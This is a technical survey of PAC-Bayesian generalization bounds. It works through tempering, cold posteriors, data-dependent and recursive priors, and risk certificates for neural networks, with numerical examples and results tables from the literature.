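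The condition must hold for every model, but *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* imposes the sub-Gaussian and sub-gamma conditions only on an average over the prior. Its proof then multiplies n such averages together. This would be correct if each example had its own model drawn from the prior, but all n examples share one model. In the paper's regression experiment, which has 20 inputs and a narrow Gaussian prior, the true Ψ is infinite from n = 200 onwards, so the sub-gamma curve that the paper plots up to a million examples is not a valid certificate over most of its range.

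The Gaussian example has the same problem. A model at distance d from the true mean μ meets the sub-Gaussian condition with s² = ½ + d², and the prior N(0,1) includes models at every distance. With γ = n, Ψ is infinite from the second observation on. If the prior excluded all models more than 2 away from μ, s² would be 4.5 and the constant would be 2.25 nats, which is more than the 1.419 nats from the noise. The actual gap between expected and empirical risk, averaged over samples, is 0.0099.

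### Tempering

Making γ smaller than n, which statisticians call tempering, shrinks the constant. If γ = √n, the term for a bounded loss becomes (b − a)²/(8√n), which goes to zero as n grows. *Improved PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Linear Regression* (2019) also notes that the bound at γ = n matches Bayesian inference but does not converge. However, a smaller γ increases the weight on the divergence from 1/n to 1/γ. For the classifier above, with n = 10,000, a divergence of 200 nats and δ = 0.05, the bound adds the following to the training loss.

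| γ | From the range of the loss | From KL and δ | Total added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (= √n) | 0.006 | 2.030 | 2.036 |
| 1,834 (best value) | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.221 |
| 10,000 (= n) | 0.603 | 0.020 | 0.624 |

With the best γ, the total shrinks roughly as √(KL/n), as in the square-root bound for error counts.

Tempering also changes which posterior minimises the bound. In the Gaussian example, the minimiser for a given γ is N(γz̄/(γ+1), 1/(γ+1)), the posterior of a Bayesian who has seen only γ observations with the same mean. At n = 100 the bound is finite only for γ below 10.5. Suppose the learner fixes γ = 8 beforehand and knows that μ lies between −1 and 1. With a sample mean of 1, the tempered posterior is N(0.889, 0.111) and its certificate is 2.15 nats. The same inequality gives the Bayes posterior a certificate of 2.25 nats. If μ is 1, however, the tempered posterior has a higher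 expected risk than the Bayes posterior (1.481 against 1.424), despite its better certificate.

γ can stay proportional to n under the Bernstein condition, which requires the variance of a model's excess loss (its loss minus that of the best model) to be at most a constant times the mean of that excess loss. The losses of nearly optimal models then almost always agree with the best model's. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (Wang and Yang, 2026) describes a result for bounded losses that meet this condition. If γ is a small enough fixed fraction of n, the average excess loss of the Gibbs posterior is at most twice the minimum, over all ρ, of the sum of the excess training loss and a constant times KL/n, with no other constant term.

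Their own results extend this to some unbounded losses and replace the minimum with an integral of the same form as the marginal likelihood. In a regular model with d parameters, minus the logarithm of that integral grows like (d/2) ln n. In the Gaussian example, this term contributes ½ ln 101 = 2.31 nats to −ln Z. In models where many parameter settings give the same predictions, the coefficient of ln n can be much smaller than d/2, so an estimate based on the number of parameters is too large.

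### From one drawn model to an average

By Jensen's inequality, the posterior predictive's log loss is at most the randomised predictor's, so these bounds also apply to it. In the Gaussian example, this step loosens the bound by only 0.005 nats.

Bounding the error rate of a majority vote needs a separate argument. Whenever the vote is wrong, models with at least half of the posterior weight are wrong, so the randomised predictor errs on that input with probability at least ½. The vote's error rate is therefore at most twice that of the randomised predictor. For the earlier classifier, whose randomised predictor has a certified error bound of 0.107, the bound for the majority vote is 0.214.

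The vote's error can nearly reach this limit of twice the randomised predictor's error, or be far lower. If 51% of the posterior weight is wrong on a tenth of the inputs and none is wrong elsewhere, the randomised predictor errs 5.1% of the time and the vote 10%. If, on every input, 49% of the weight is wrong, the randomised predictor errs 49% of the time and the vote never does. The vote's error depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. A second-order bound accounts for this by limiting the vote's error to four times the probability that two independently drawn models are both wrong. If each model errs on 10% of inputs but two random models err together on only 1%, the factor-two bound is 20% and the second-order bound is 4%.

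*Learning under Model Misspecification* (Masegosa, 2019) makes a similar correction for log loss. It subtracts from the average loss a term proportional to the variance of the probabilities that the models give to the observed outcome. The bound in *PAC^m-Bayes* (Morningstar, Alemi and Dillon, 2020) instead averages the forecasts of m models drawn from the posterior before taking the logarithm. With m = 1 the resulting loss is that of the randomised predictor, and as m grows it falls towards the loss of the posterior predictive. The example of two equally weighted models that give probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 to the observed event shows how much of the gap between the average loss and the posterior predictive's loss each method closes.

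| Quantity | Log loss in nats |
|---|---|
| Randomised predictor, average | 1.204 |
| Masegosa's second-order bound | 1.105 |
| Masegosa's tighter version | 0.992 |
| Average of two drawn models | 0.949 |
| Average of four drawn models | 0.801 |
| Posterior predictive | 0.693 |

### When no single model is right

The difference between the first and last rows of the table affects which posterior a learner should choose. As the sample grows, the Bayes posterior concentrates on the single model with the lowest expected risk. Masegosa proved that this distribution is also the best for averaged prediction only if no mixture of models predicts better than the best single model. A well-specified model class always meets this condition because its best model is the true distribution, but a misspecified class may not.

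The Gaussian example becomes misspecified if the noise has variance 4 while the model still assumes 1. The best single model, w = μ, then has an expected risk of 2.919 nats. The Bayes posterior predictive has an average loss of 2.924 at n = 100 and approaches 2.919 with more data. If w is instead distributed as N(μ, 3), the averaged forecast is N(μ, 4), which is the true distribution, and the loss falls to 2.112. More data does not move the Bayes posterior towards this solution. Its variance at n = 100 is 1/101 regardless of the observations, so a narrow posterior is not evidence that the model is correct.

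The spread of w under the wide distribution N(μ, 3) stands in for noise that the model leaves out. It does not represent uncertainty about the mean, which the learner may know almost exactly. Morningstar and colleagues therefore distinguish inference, where the goal is to find the right parameter value, from prediction. The two goals can conflict only when the model is misspecified.

Their experiments show that the conflict can be large. In a toy problem, they fitted a normal distribution with unit variance to five points from a mixture of two well-separated, wider normals. The KL divergence from the true distribution to the predictive distribution was 9.6 bits for the Bayes posterior, 10.0 bits for the best single model (which Bayesian inference reaches with infinite data), and 0.38 bits for the multi-sample objective (1 bit is 0.693 nats).

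They then trained small neural networks on 10,000 points from three regression problems with deliberately wrong noise models. Standard variational inference, which searches a simple family of distributions for the one closest to the Bayes posterior, ended with divergences of 46.2, 20.3 and 14.2 from the truth. Masegosa's tighter objective reduced these to 2.2, 1.2 and 11.6, and the multi-sample objective reduced them to 0.2, 0.03 and 0.15. All the methods did well on the mixture problem when the model had the correct two-component form, so correcting the model is an alternative to changing the posterior.

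Masegosa's own tests on images gave more mixed results. The second-order methods usually beat their standard counterparts on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), but on CIFAR-10 classification no variational method beat a single network trained in the ordinary way.

Both proposals come with PAC-Bayes theorems, but neither theorem gives a numerical certificate in these experiments because each contains a version of Ψ that depends on the unknown data distribution. This term does not depend on the posterior, so a learner can ignore it during training but not when computing a bound. Masegosa's theorem also requires the model's probability densities to have an upper limit. *Loss function based second-order Jensen inequality* (2021) derives a related inequality and confirms that the advantage over the Bayes posterior disappears when the model is well-specified.

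### Cold posteriors

In neural networks, the Bayes posterior can predict worse than a "cold" posterior, which does not follow from Bayes' rule. A tempered posterior is proportional to the product of prior and likelihood raised to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature. T = 1 gives the Bayes posterior, and T < 1 gives a cold posterior, which is narrower, as if the learner had counted each example 1/T times. Setting γ = n/T is closely related but tempers only the likelihood. Cold posteriors therefore correspond to γ above n, whereas the bounds favour γ below n. Statisticians concerned about misspecification have also usually recommended T > 1, so that the posterior concentrates more slowly.

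Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) made the effect widely known in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* They sampled networks from the posterior and averaged the networks' predictions. On CIFAR-10, the average at T = 1 predicted worse than one network trained by ordinary gradient descent. Accuracy and log loss both improved markedly once T fell below 0.1, and the advantage persisted down to T = 0.0001. On a set of film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues also found that many earlier papers had used cold posteriors, in one case because of a programming mistake.

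They then tested possible causes. Their sampler agreed closely with a more exact one on small networks, and T = 1 was best there when the data came from the prior. The effect remained when they changed the batch size and when they removed training practices that do not correspond to a proper likelihood, though they called the second experiment slightly inconclusive. The prior seemed a more likely cause, because a network drawn from the standard normal prior on the weights tended to assign nearly all images to the same few classes. But changing the prior's variance did not remove the effect, and Wenzel and colleagues left the cause open.

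*Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) reviews several causes that later researchers proposed for the cold posterior effect. One is data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. Izmailov and colleagues attributed most of the effect in their 2021 experiments to it, but Nabarro and colleagues found in 2022 that the effect can persist when the model treats augmentation in a principled way. A second is a wrong likelihood, since curators filter and clean image datasets in ways the model ignores. A third is the prior. Fortuin and colleagues reported in 2022 that heavy-tailed priors weakened the effect.

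The fourth explanation requires no error in the model. In *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) studied the common approximation that treats all weights as independent. For linear regression with a prior of equal variance in every direction, they proved that this approximation is underconfident, on average, about inputs like the training data, although statisticians usually describe it as overconfident.

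A linear model has two inputs that are always equal in training, each +1 or −1. It is fitted to 100 examples with noise variance 1 and a N(0,1) prior on each weight. The data determine the sum of the two weights but not their difference. At a typical input (1, 1), the prediction has variance 0.010 under the exact posterior and 0.020 under the factorised approximation. At the input (1, −1), which never occurs in training, the exact variance is 2 and the approximate one is still 0.020. Cooling the approximation to T = 0.5 halves its variance, which corrects the error at (1, 1) but worsens the one at (1, −1). With 100 identical inputs instead of two, the approximate variance at a typical input is 0.99, while the exact value is 0.01. Consistent with this example, Odgers and colleagues found that cold posteriors help on familiar data and warm ones on unfamiliar data.

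Cheng and colleagues compared the prior and the approximation method as possible causes of the cold posterior effect. They trained networks on three image datasets without data augmentation, using four families of prior and temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷. The choice of prior family made little difference. The effect was pronounced for methods that treat the weights as independent, mixed for a Gaussian approximation around a single trained network, and weak for methods that train several networks and push them apart. Since the effect appeared without augmentation, augmentation cannot be a necessary cause. Their evidence against the prior as a cause is weaker, because they tested only simple families with fixed settings and did limited tuning of each method.

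As of late 2026, the evidence suggests that several causes can each produce the effect. For the techniques that practitioners use, the approximation method is now the best-supported cause. The effect also appears outside image classification. *Priors Matter* (2025) found that Bayesian agents learning to play simple video games scored higher at lower temperatures. The same paper cites a proof that temperature does not affect predictive performance under certain conditions, including a large sample. In the Gaussian example, this is already nearly true at n = 100, where cooling the posterior from T = 1 to a single point changes the average excess risk only from 0.00493 to 0.00495 nats.

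Cooling increases the posterior's KL divergence from the prior. Dividing the posterior variance by ten adds about 1.15 nats per parameter, which raises the divergence from 2.30 to 3.45 in the Gaussian example. For a network with a million weights, the same cooling adds more than a million nats. A cold posterior can therefore predict better on test data and still have a worse certificate.

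## Choosing the prior, and using one posterior as the next prior

The 200 nats of divergence between the classifier's posterior and its prior raise the certified error from 0.059 to 0.107. A prior closer to the posterior would remove some of this increase, but the prior must be chosen before anyone has seen the data that the posterior depends on. The usual choice is an uninformed prior, which spreads its weight widely so that no model is ruled out. All the data can then count towards the bound, but the divergence is large when there are many parameters.

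### How much a better prior can save

For a given learning method, the best prior that does not depend on the sample is the average of the posteriors the method would produce over all possible samples. Langford and Blum showed in 2003 that this average minimises the expected divergence. Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds*, call it the oracle prior, because computing it requires the true data distribution. In the Gaussian example with n = 100 and a true mean of 0.5, the expected divergence is 1.94 nats with the prior N(0,1) and 0.34 nats with the oracle prior, N(0.495, 0.0197).

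Dziugaite and colleagues found that a prior learned from part of the data can give a tighter bound than even the oracle prior. Their example is a linear classifier trained on 100 points, where most input dimensions are pure noise. The learner goes through the points once with shrinking steps, so the noise in the first few points has the most influence on the final weights. Even perfect knowledge of the data distribution can't predict that noise, so the oracle prior gives a vacuous bound. The posterior still learns from all 100 points, but if the prior may depend on the first 24 and the bound uses only the other 76, the bound is about 0.15.

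### A prior learned from part of the data

The general recipe is to split the sample into S₁ and S₂, learn a prior π₁ from S₁, and compute the bound on S₂. The posterior may use both parts. *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) gives the bound in its kl form, with π₁ as the prior, the average loss on S₂ as the training error, and the size of S₂ in place of n. Learning the prior this way usually makes the divergence much smaller, but the bound then divides it by the size of S₂, which is also much smaller than n.

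For the classifier, suppose that the 200 nats come from about 49 well-determined parameters, as in the earlier comparison. If π₁ is the learner's own posterior after n₁ examples, the final posterior's KL divergence from π₁ averages ½ ln(n/n₁) nats per parameter. This is exact for Gaussian posteriors whose width matches their sampling error. With an error of 0.05 on S₂, the bounds are as follows.

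| Examples used for the prior | KL in nats | Examples left for the bound | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 10,000 | 0.107 |
| 1,000 | 56 | 9,000 | 0.080 |
| 5,000 | 17 | 5,000 | 0.075 |
| 9,000 | 2.6 | 1,000 | 0.086 |

The first thousand examples used to train the prior provide most of the improvement. Beyond some point, using more hardly improves the prior and leaves too few examples for a tight bound. For linear bounds like Catoni's, Dziugaite and colleagues state that training the prior on some of the data tightens the bound when the reduction in divergence per example exceeds the increase in ln(1/δ) per example, plus any increase in measured error from evaluating the posterior on only a subset.

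In 2007, Ambroladze and colleagues proposed using part of the training data to choose the prior, and found that this sometimes made the bound worse. But Dziugaite and colleagues used data-dependent priors to get an error bound of 11% for neural networks on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. The best published bound had been 46%.

### Bounding the difference from a reference model

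A learner that has already set S₁ aside can use it for a second purpose. Mhammedi, Grünwald and Guedj (2019), in *PAC-Bayes Un-Expected Bernstein Inequality*, fit a single reference model h* to part of the data and bound the posterior's loss relative to it. In its simplest form the decomposition is

E_ρ[L(w)] = E_ρ[L(w) − L(h*)] + L(h*).

The last term concerns one model that S₂ did not influence, so its bound has no KL term. The bound on the first term, the excess loss over the reference, does have a KL term, but the excess loss varies much less from example to example than the loss itself. Suppose the classifier and the reference are each wrong on 5% of cases, and that one is right and the other wrong on only 1% of cases. The variance of the excess loss is then 0.01, compared with 0.0475 for the loss itself.

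The kl form can't exploit this, because it is built for losses that are 0 or 1, and the difference can be −1, 0 or 1. *Split-kl and PAC-Bayes-split-kl Inequalities for Ternary Random Variables* writes the difference as −1 plus two quantities that are each 0 or 1, and applies the kl form to each. The first is 1 when the difference is at least 0, and the second is 1 when the difference is at least 1.

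Bounding the excess loss helps more when more divergence remains. With the prior from 5,000 examples, which leaves 17 nats, the excess-loss bound for the classifier is 0.074, barely below the 0.075 obtained without a reference model. With a poorer prior that left 200 nats, the two bounds would be 0.116 and 0.138. The excess-loss bound also includes a bound on the reference model's error, which here is about 0.009 above the measured error.

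Mhammedi and colleagues also avoid wasting half of the sample by learning a prior from each half and using it with the other half. All n examples then count, but the two divergences add. For the classifier this changes little, since 34 nats over 10,000 examples is the same rate as 17 over 5,000. They tested their bound on eight standard datasets, using logistic regression with Gaussian noise on the weights. On the two smallest it was looser than Maurer's kl form with an uninformed prior, for example 0.521 against 0.411 at n = 244. It was tighter on the other six, and at n = 24,130 it gave 0.195 against 0.234, where the underlying classifier had a test error of 0.168. The two bounds differ in both the prior and the use of a reference, so this comparison does not separate their effects. In additional experiments, informed priors alone substantially improved the older bounds when the learner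 was stable, meaning that it made similar predictions whether trained on half the data or all of it.

### The confidence that a split throws away

A Bayesian doesn't face this trade-off. *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (2025) describes a learner that uses its previous posterior as the prior for each new dataset. In the Gaussian example, updating on 50 observations and then another 50 gives exactly the same posterior as updating on all 100 at once. The posterior after the first 50 has variance 1/51, which reflects how much data went into it.

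In a PAC-Bayes bound, a narrow prior doesn't count as evidence, because the bound has to hold for every prior, including a narrow one that somebody made up. Whether the prior was learned from ten examples or a million, the bound counts only the examples that came afterwards. Seldin describes this as a leaky pipeline. If the classifier's data arrived in ten batches of 1,000 and the learner replaced its prior after each, the final certificate would be 0.086, the last row of the table. The first 9,000 examples would contribute to the guarantee only by shaping the prior.

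### Recursive PAC-Bayes

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive PAC-Bayes*, found a way to carry that confidence forward. Earlier researchers had updated priors sequentially, but their guarantees covered an average over many posteriors in the sequence, and other sequential methods kept the prior fixed. Wu and colleagues start from an identity:

E_ρ[L] = E_ρ[ L − κ E_π[L] ] + κ E_π[L].

Here π is the prior learned from S₁, and κ is a discount between 0 and 1. Wu and colleagues write the discount as γ, but γ already denotes the data weight in the Gibbs posterior. The first term on the right is the posterior's loss minus the prior's discounted loss, and the second is that discounted loss.

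The second term, like the one on the left, is the expected risk of a randomised predictor, so it can have its own PAC-Bayes bound, with π as the posterior and an uninformed π₀ as the prior. A PAC-Bayes bound holds for all posteriors at once, including those built from only part of the sample. So although the learner built π from S₁ alone, the bound on its risk can use every example in S₁ and S₂. Its denominator is then n, whereas a simple split would leave only the size of S₂.

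The bound on the excess loss uses only S₂, because π is a valid prior only for data that did not influence it. The discount κ must not depend on S₂ either, since that would bias the estimate of the excess loss.

The same step can be repeated. With three blocks of data the learner builds π₁, π₂ and π₃ in turn, and the identity expands to

E_π₃[L] = E_π₃[ L − κ E_π₂[L] ] + κ E_π₂[ L − κ E_π₁[L] ] + κ² E_π₁[L].

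| Term | Data the new posterior may depend on | Data that evaluate the term |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of π₁ | S₁ | S₁, S₂, S₃ |
| Excess loss of π₂ over κ × risk of π₁ | S₁, S₂ | S₂, S₃ |
| Excess loss of π₃ over κ × risk of π₂ | S₁, S₂, S₃ | S₃ |

Let 𝓔ₜ be the bound on the excess loss at step t, and Bₜ the bound on the risk of πₜ. Then

Bₜ = 𝓔ₜ + κ Bₜ₋₁,

starting from the ordinary kl form B₁. Each of the T bounds has a failure probability of δ/T, so all of them hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. The first divergence, from the uninformed prior, is often large, but the largest sample divides it and the discount shrinks it at every later step.

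To estimate the excess loss, the learner draws a fresh model from the previous posterior for each example and subtracts κ times its error from the error of a model drawn from the new posterior. The result is −κ, 0, 1 − κ or 1. Wu and colleagues extended the split-kl method to any finite number of values, so it can split the excess loss into three yes-or-no quantities.

Substituting the recursion into Bₜ < Bₜ₋₁ shows that a step improves the bound only if κ < 1 − 𝓔ₜ/Bₜ₋₁. At κ = 0 the recursion is a simple split, and at κ = 1 the errors in the excess-loss bounds accumulate without discount. Seldin points out that a learner can choose κ from a fixed list, as with λ in Catoni's bound.

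On the running classifier, recursion with two halves and κ = ½ gives a worse bound than the simple split. Suppose that π₁ and the final posterior both err on 5% of cases and differ in correctness on 1%. The divergence of π₁ from the uninformed prior is 184 nats, so B₁ = 0.105. The excess-loss bound is 0.046, and adding κB₁ = 0.052 gives a total of 0.098, against 0.075 for the simple split. Adding half of the loose bound B₁ is not worthwhile when the two posteriors are only 17 nats apart. Recursion helps when one split is too crude to produce a good prior.

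### Results on MNIST and Fashion MNIST

Wu and colleagues compared the methods on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, each with 60,000 training images, and repeated every experiment five times. The posteriors were Gaussians over the weights of small neural networks, with all weights independent. The two baselines that need a data split used half the data for the prior. The recursive runs used κ = ½ and blocks that roughly doubled in size, so the last block always held 30,000 images. The test error is that of the randomised predictor.

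| Method | MNIST test error | MNIST bound | Fashion MNIST test error | Fashion MNIST bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed prior, all data | 0.335 | 0.457 | 0.384 | 0.464 |
| Prior from half the data | 0.371 | 0.408 | 0.413 | 0.440 |
| Same, with excess loss | 0.151 | 0.192 | 0.285 | 0.342 |
| Recursive, 2 steps | 0.139 | 0.321 | 0.266 | 0.404 |
| Recursive, 4 steps | 0.109 | 0.203 | 0.213 | 0.293 |
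| Recursive, 6 steps | 0.101 | 0.166 | 0.198 | 0.255 |
| Recursive, 8 steps | 0.097 | 0.158 | 0.192 | 0.242 |

Each method trained its own posterior by minimising its own bound, so the rows differ in their predictors as well as their bounds. In the second row, learning the prior from half of the MNIST data cut the divergence per example from 0.023 to 0.0008 and the bound from 0.457 to 0.408, but test error rose from 0.335 to 0.371. The divergence penalty kept the posterior close to the learned prior, which was a poor predictor.

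With two steps, recursion gives a lower test error than the excess-loss method but a much looser bound. It needs six steps to give a tighter bound than the excess-loss method on MNIST, and four on Fashion MNIST. The excess-loss figures for MNIST need some caution because two of them are hard to reconcile. According to the paper's appendix, the posterior erred less often than the reference network on the second half of the training data, where the network's error was 2.6%, yet the posterior's error on the whole training set was 15.7%.

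The reference network is also the strongest competitor in the experiment. It is an ordinary network trained on 30,000 images, and a bound without a KL term certifies that its MNIST error is at most 0.029, compared with 0.158 for the best recursive certificate. Recursion improved greatly on earlier ways of updating a PAC-Bayes prior, but in this experiment, training an ordinary network on half the data and using the other half for the bound gave a much more accurate predictor and a much tighter guarantee.

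### The eight steps one by one

Of these experiments, the eight-step MNIST run comes closest to showing a posterior stabilize. The third column is KL(new‖old) divided by the number of examples used to evaluate the step. At step 1, "old" is the uninformed prior.

| Step | Evaluation examples | KL(new‖old) per example | Excess-loss bound 𝓔ₜ | Risk bound Bₜ | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60,000 | 0.009 | – | 0.612 | 0.532 |
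| 2 | 59,532 | 0.031 | 0.114 | 0.421 | 0.215 |
| 3 | 59,063 | 0.013 | 0.125 | 0.336 | 0.146 |
| 4 | 58,125 | 0.005 | 0.099 | 0.267 | 0.120 |
| 5 | 56,250 | 0.002 | 0.083 | 0.217 | 0.111 |
| 6 | 52,500 | 0.001 | 0.076 | 0.185 | 0.104 |
| 7 | 45,000 | 0.0008 | 0.073 | 0.166 | 0.099 |
| 8 | 30,000 | 0.0006 | 0.074 | 0.158 | 0.097 |

The posterior moved about 1,850 nats in KL divergence at step 2 and about 18 at step 8. In this run, test error fell quickly while the divergence was large and slowly once it was small.

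The steady fall of the risk bound Bₜ is weak evidence of convergence, because the recursion can lower Bₜ even when the excess-loss bound 𝓔ₜ does not improve. Between steps 7 and 8, 𝓔ₜ rose slightly, from 0.073 to 0.074, but Bₜ still fell from 0.166 to 0.158 because the recursion halved a smaller inherited bound. If 𝓔ₜ stayed at 0.074, Bₜ would approach 0.074/(1 − ½) = 0.148, so further steps would tighten it by only about 0.01, even though the test error is already below 0.10.

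A small divergence also does not show that the learner has found a good predictor. On MNIST, the simple-split baseline and step 7 of the recursion both ended 0.0008 nats per example from their priors, but their test errors were 0.371 and 0.099, respectively. A learner that stopped updating would have a divergence of zero whatever its error rate.

The posteriors may move so little partly because the training objective penalises distance from the previous posterior. The size of the network suggests that this happened here. In a regular Bayesian model, doubling the data moves the posterior by about ½ ln 2 = 0.35 nats per parameter, as in the classifier table. The MNIST network has about 1.2 million weights, so the same rule would give more than 400,000 nats. Step 8 doubled the data from 30,000 to 60,000 images and moved the posterior by only 18 nats. Neural networks are far from regular models,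 so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most of the weights hardly changed with the new data. The ordinary network's error of 2.6% after 30,000 images also shows that the data could support a much better predictor than the one the sequence was levelling off at.

Under the theorem, a learner can pick any step because all eight bounds hold simultaneously, but stopping early doesn't reduce the number of labels needed for these bounds. The bound at step 3 uses 59,063 examples, most of them from blocks the learner has not yet trained on. A learner who stopped collecting data after step 3 would have only 1,875 examples, and the bound would be much looser.

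### Later work

Wu and colleagues used error counts as their loss. Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates*, restated the recursion for any bounded loss and applied it to control policies for five simulated robots. They trained each policy, froze it, ran it for 100 episodes, and fitted a network to predict the total discounted reward the policy would go on to collect. The certificate bounds the error of that prediction but does not directly bound how often the robot falls over.

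Bounds generally became tighter with deeper recursion. In the most complex environment, a humanoid, six-step recursive bounds were about as tight as non-recursive bounds with twice as much data, which matters when each episode takes time on a physical machine. For the better-trained policies, the recursive bounds correlated above 0.9 with the actual test errors in almost all environments. The evidence comes from one training algorithm and one physics simulator. Successive moments in an episode are also strongly correlated, which Tasdighi and colleagues handled by thinning the data rather than by changing the theorem.

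*PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the dependence by multiplying the divergence in its bound by the mixing time, roughly the number of steps before the system's state stops depending on where it started. Its algorithm also uses the bound during training. Every 20,000 steps, it collects fresh trajectories, updates a Gaussian posterior over policies and recomputes the certificate. It occasionally moves the prior part of the way towards the current posterior, by smaller amounts as training goes on. Without these moves, the divergence became very large and the penalty pulled the policy back towards its starting point.

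On four simulated robots, the certificates tightened during training, and the policies performed about as well as those from the standard algorithm. The theorem requires a prior that is independent of the trajectories in the bound, so the algorithm must move the prior before it collects them. A guarantee covering every certificate in a run would need a smaller δ for each, as in the recursion. The mixing time is also an estimate, and Zitouni and colleagues use the largest of several because one that is too low makes the certificate overconfident.

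Their moving prior is closer to a repeated simple split than to Recursive PAC-Bayes. Old trajectories improve the prior, but only the fresh ones count in the bound, so it still loses the confidence information from earlier data. Wu and colleagues left open whether the recursion can work on data that arrive in a stream, in blocks whose sizes the learner doesn't choose.

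## Neural networks, approximate posteriors and the held-out test

Ordinary training gives a neural network one value for each weight. A single network has infinite KL divergence from a continuous prior, so the bounds do not apply to it directly. Researchers avoid this either by adding noise to the weights, which turns the network into a randomised predictor, or by rounding the weights so that only finitely many networks are possible. Both methods now give non-vacuous bounds for large networks, though a test on held-out data usually gives a tighter bound.

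### Certifying a network with random weights

The usual posterior gives each weight its own normal distribution, independent of the others. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, describe the whole procedure, which builds on one that Langford and Caruana proposed in 2001. If a weight has prior mean μ₀ and variance s₀, and posterior mean μ and variance s, its divergence is

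½[ ln(s₀/s) + (μ − μ₀)²/s₀ + s/s₀ − 1 ],

and the total is the sum over all weights. A weight that keeps its prior distribution adds nothing. Shrinking a weight's standard deviation to a tenth of its prior value adds 1.81 nats, even if the mean stays put. A network with a million weights can therefore have a small divergence if most of the weights can vary freely without affecting its predictions.

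Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, centred the prior on the network's random initial weights instead of zero, so that the divergence depends on how far the weights move during training.

Gradient descent then adjusts the posterior to lower a PAC-Bayes bound. At each step the learner draws one set of weights from the current posterior, computes the loss and updates the means and variances. Error counts have no useful gradient, so Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues train with log loss, which they cap by keeping every predicted probability at or above 0.00001. After training, they compute the certificate for the error rate.

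That certificate needs the posterior's average training error, and nobody can average over infinitely many networks. The learner instead draws m networks, averages their training errors, and allows for the sampling error. Write kl⁻¹(q, c) for the largest p with kl(q‖p) ≤ c. With probability at least 1 − δ′ over the draws, the true average is at most kl⁻¹(sampled average, ln(2/δ′)/m). Putting this limit into the kl form gives

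E_ρ[L] ≤ kl⁻¹( kl⁻¹(sampled average, ln(2/δ′)/m), (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ))/n ),

with probability at least 1 − δ − δ′. For the running classifier, with a sampled average of 0.05 and δ′ = 0.01, the bound of 0.107 rises as follows.

| Networks sampled | Limit on training error | Bound on expected error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.076 | 0.141 |
| 10,000 | 0.057 | 0.117 |
| 150,000 | 0.052 | 0.110 |

Each sampled network has to process the whole training set, so the last row takes 150,000 passes through the data. Dziugaite and Roy used that many, as did Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues. The extra term requires more computing time but no extra labels.

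### What survives when the posterior is approximate

Nobody can compute the exact Bayes posterior of a large neural network, and independent normal distributions over the weights may approximate it badly. A PAC-Bayes bound still holds because it covers whichever distribution the learner actually draws from, even if training stops early. A poor approximation leads to a higher training error or a larger KL divergence from the prior, and the learner can measure both.

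Results that assume the exact Bayes or Gibbs posterior do not carry over. One is the link to the marginal likelihood. For any posterior ρ under log loss,

n·E_ρ[L̂(w)] + KL(ρ‖π) = −ln Z + KL(ρ‖ρₙ),

where ρₙ is the Bayes posterior. An approximation therefore overstates −ln Z by KL(ρ‖ρₙ), which the learner does not know and which may differ between models, so comparing models by this sum can rank them wrongly. Wang and Yang's rates for Gibbs posteriors do not automatically apply either.

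Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues point to a subtler failure in the 2018 work of Dziugaite and Roy, who learned a prior from the whole training set and then reused the same data in the bound. Differential privacy can justify this if the bound includes a correction term. Dziugaite and Roy's algorithm, a noisy form of gradient descent, is differentially private in its limiting distribution, but they had no privacy guarantee for a finite run.

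Some approximations give no certificate. The samplers that Wenzel and colleagues used produce networks but no formula for the density they are sampled from, so the learner cannot compute the divergence. An ensemble of ten trained networks has infinite divergence from a continuous prior, as a single network does.

The certificate also covers only the randomised predictor, while most people deploy one fixed network. In one of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, the randomised predictor had a test error of 0.092 and the network at the posterior mean had 0.056, but the certificate of 0.316 applied only to the randomised predictor. A margin condition can extend the guarantee to the fixed network. Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, start from a theorem for noise that, with probability at least ½, changes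 no output by more than a quarter of a chosen margin on any input. The fixed network's error is then at most the share of training examples that it gets wrong or gets right by less than the margin, plus 4√((KL + ln(6n/δ))/(n − 1)). With the running classifier's 200 nats and 10,000 examples, the added term is 0.585, so the bound is vacuous even if the network classifies every training example correctly by at least the margin.

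### Bounds for deep networks and language models

Langford and Caruana's networks had two hidden units. Dziugaite and Roy applied the approach to networks with between 326,000 and 2.4 million weights, which they trained on 55,000 MNIST images to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Their bounds on the error were between 0.161 and 0.223, and the randomised networks' test errors were about 0.03. The network with 471,000 weights had a KL divergence of 5,144 nats, or about 0.011 per weight.

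Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues moved to all ten digits and used training objectives that are tighter at low error rates. With a prior centred on random weights, their convolutional network had a certificate of 0.217 and a test error of 0.051. Reducing the weight on the divergence during training lowered the test error to 0.015 but raised the certificate to 0.365. A prior learned from half the images lowered the certificate to 0.0155, with a test error of 0.0104. The final posterior was then only a few nats from the prior, and the prior's mean network had the same test error.

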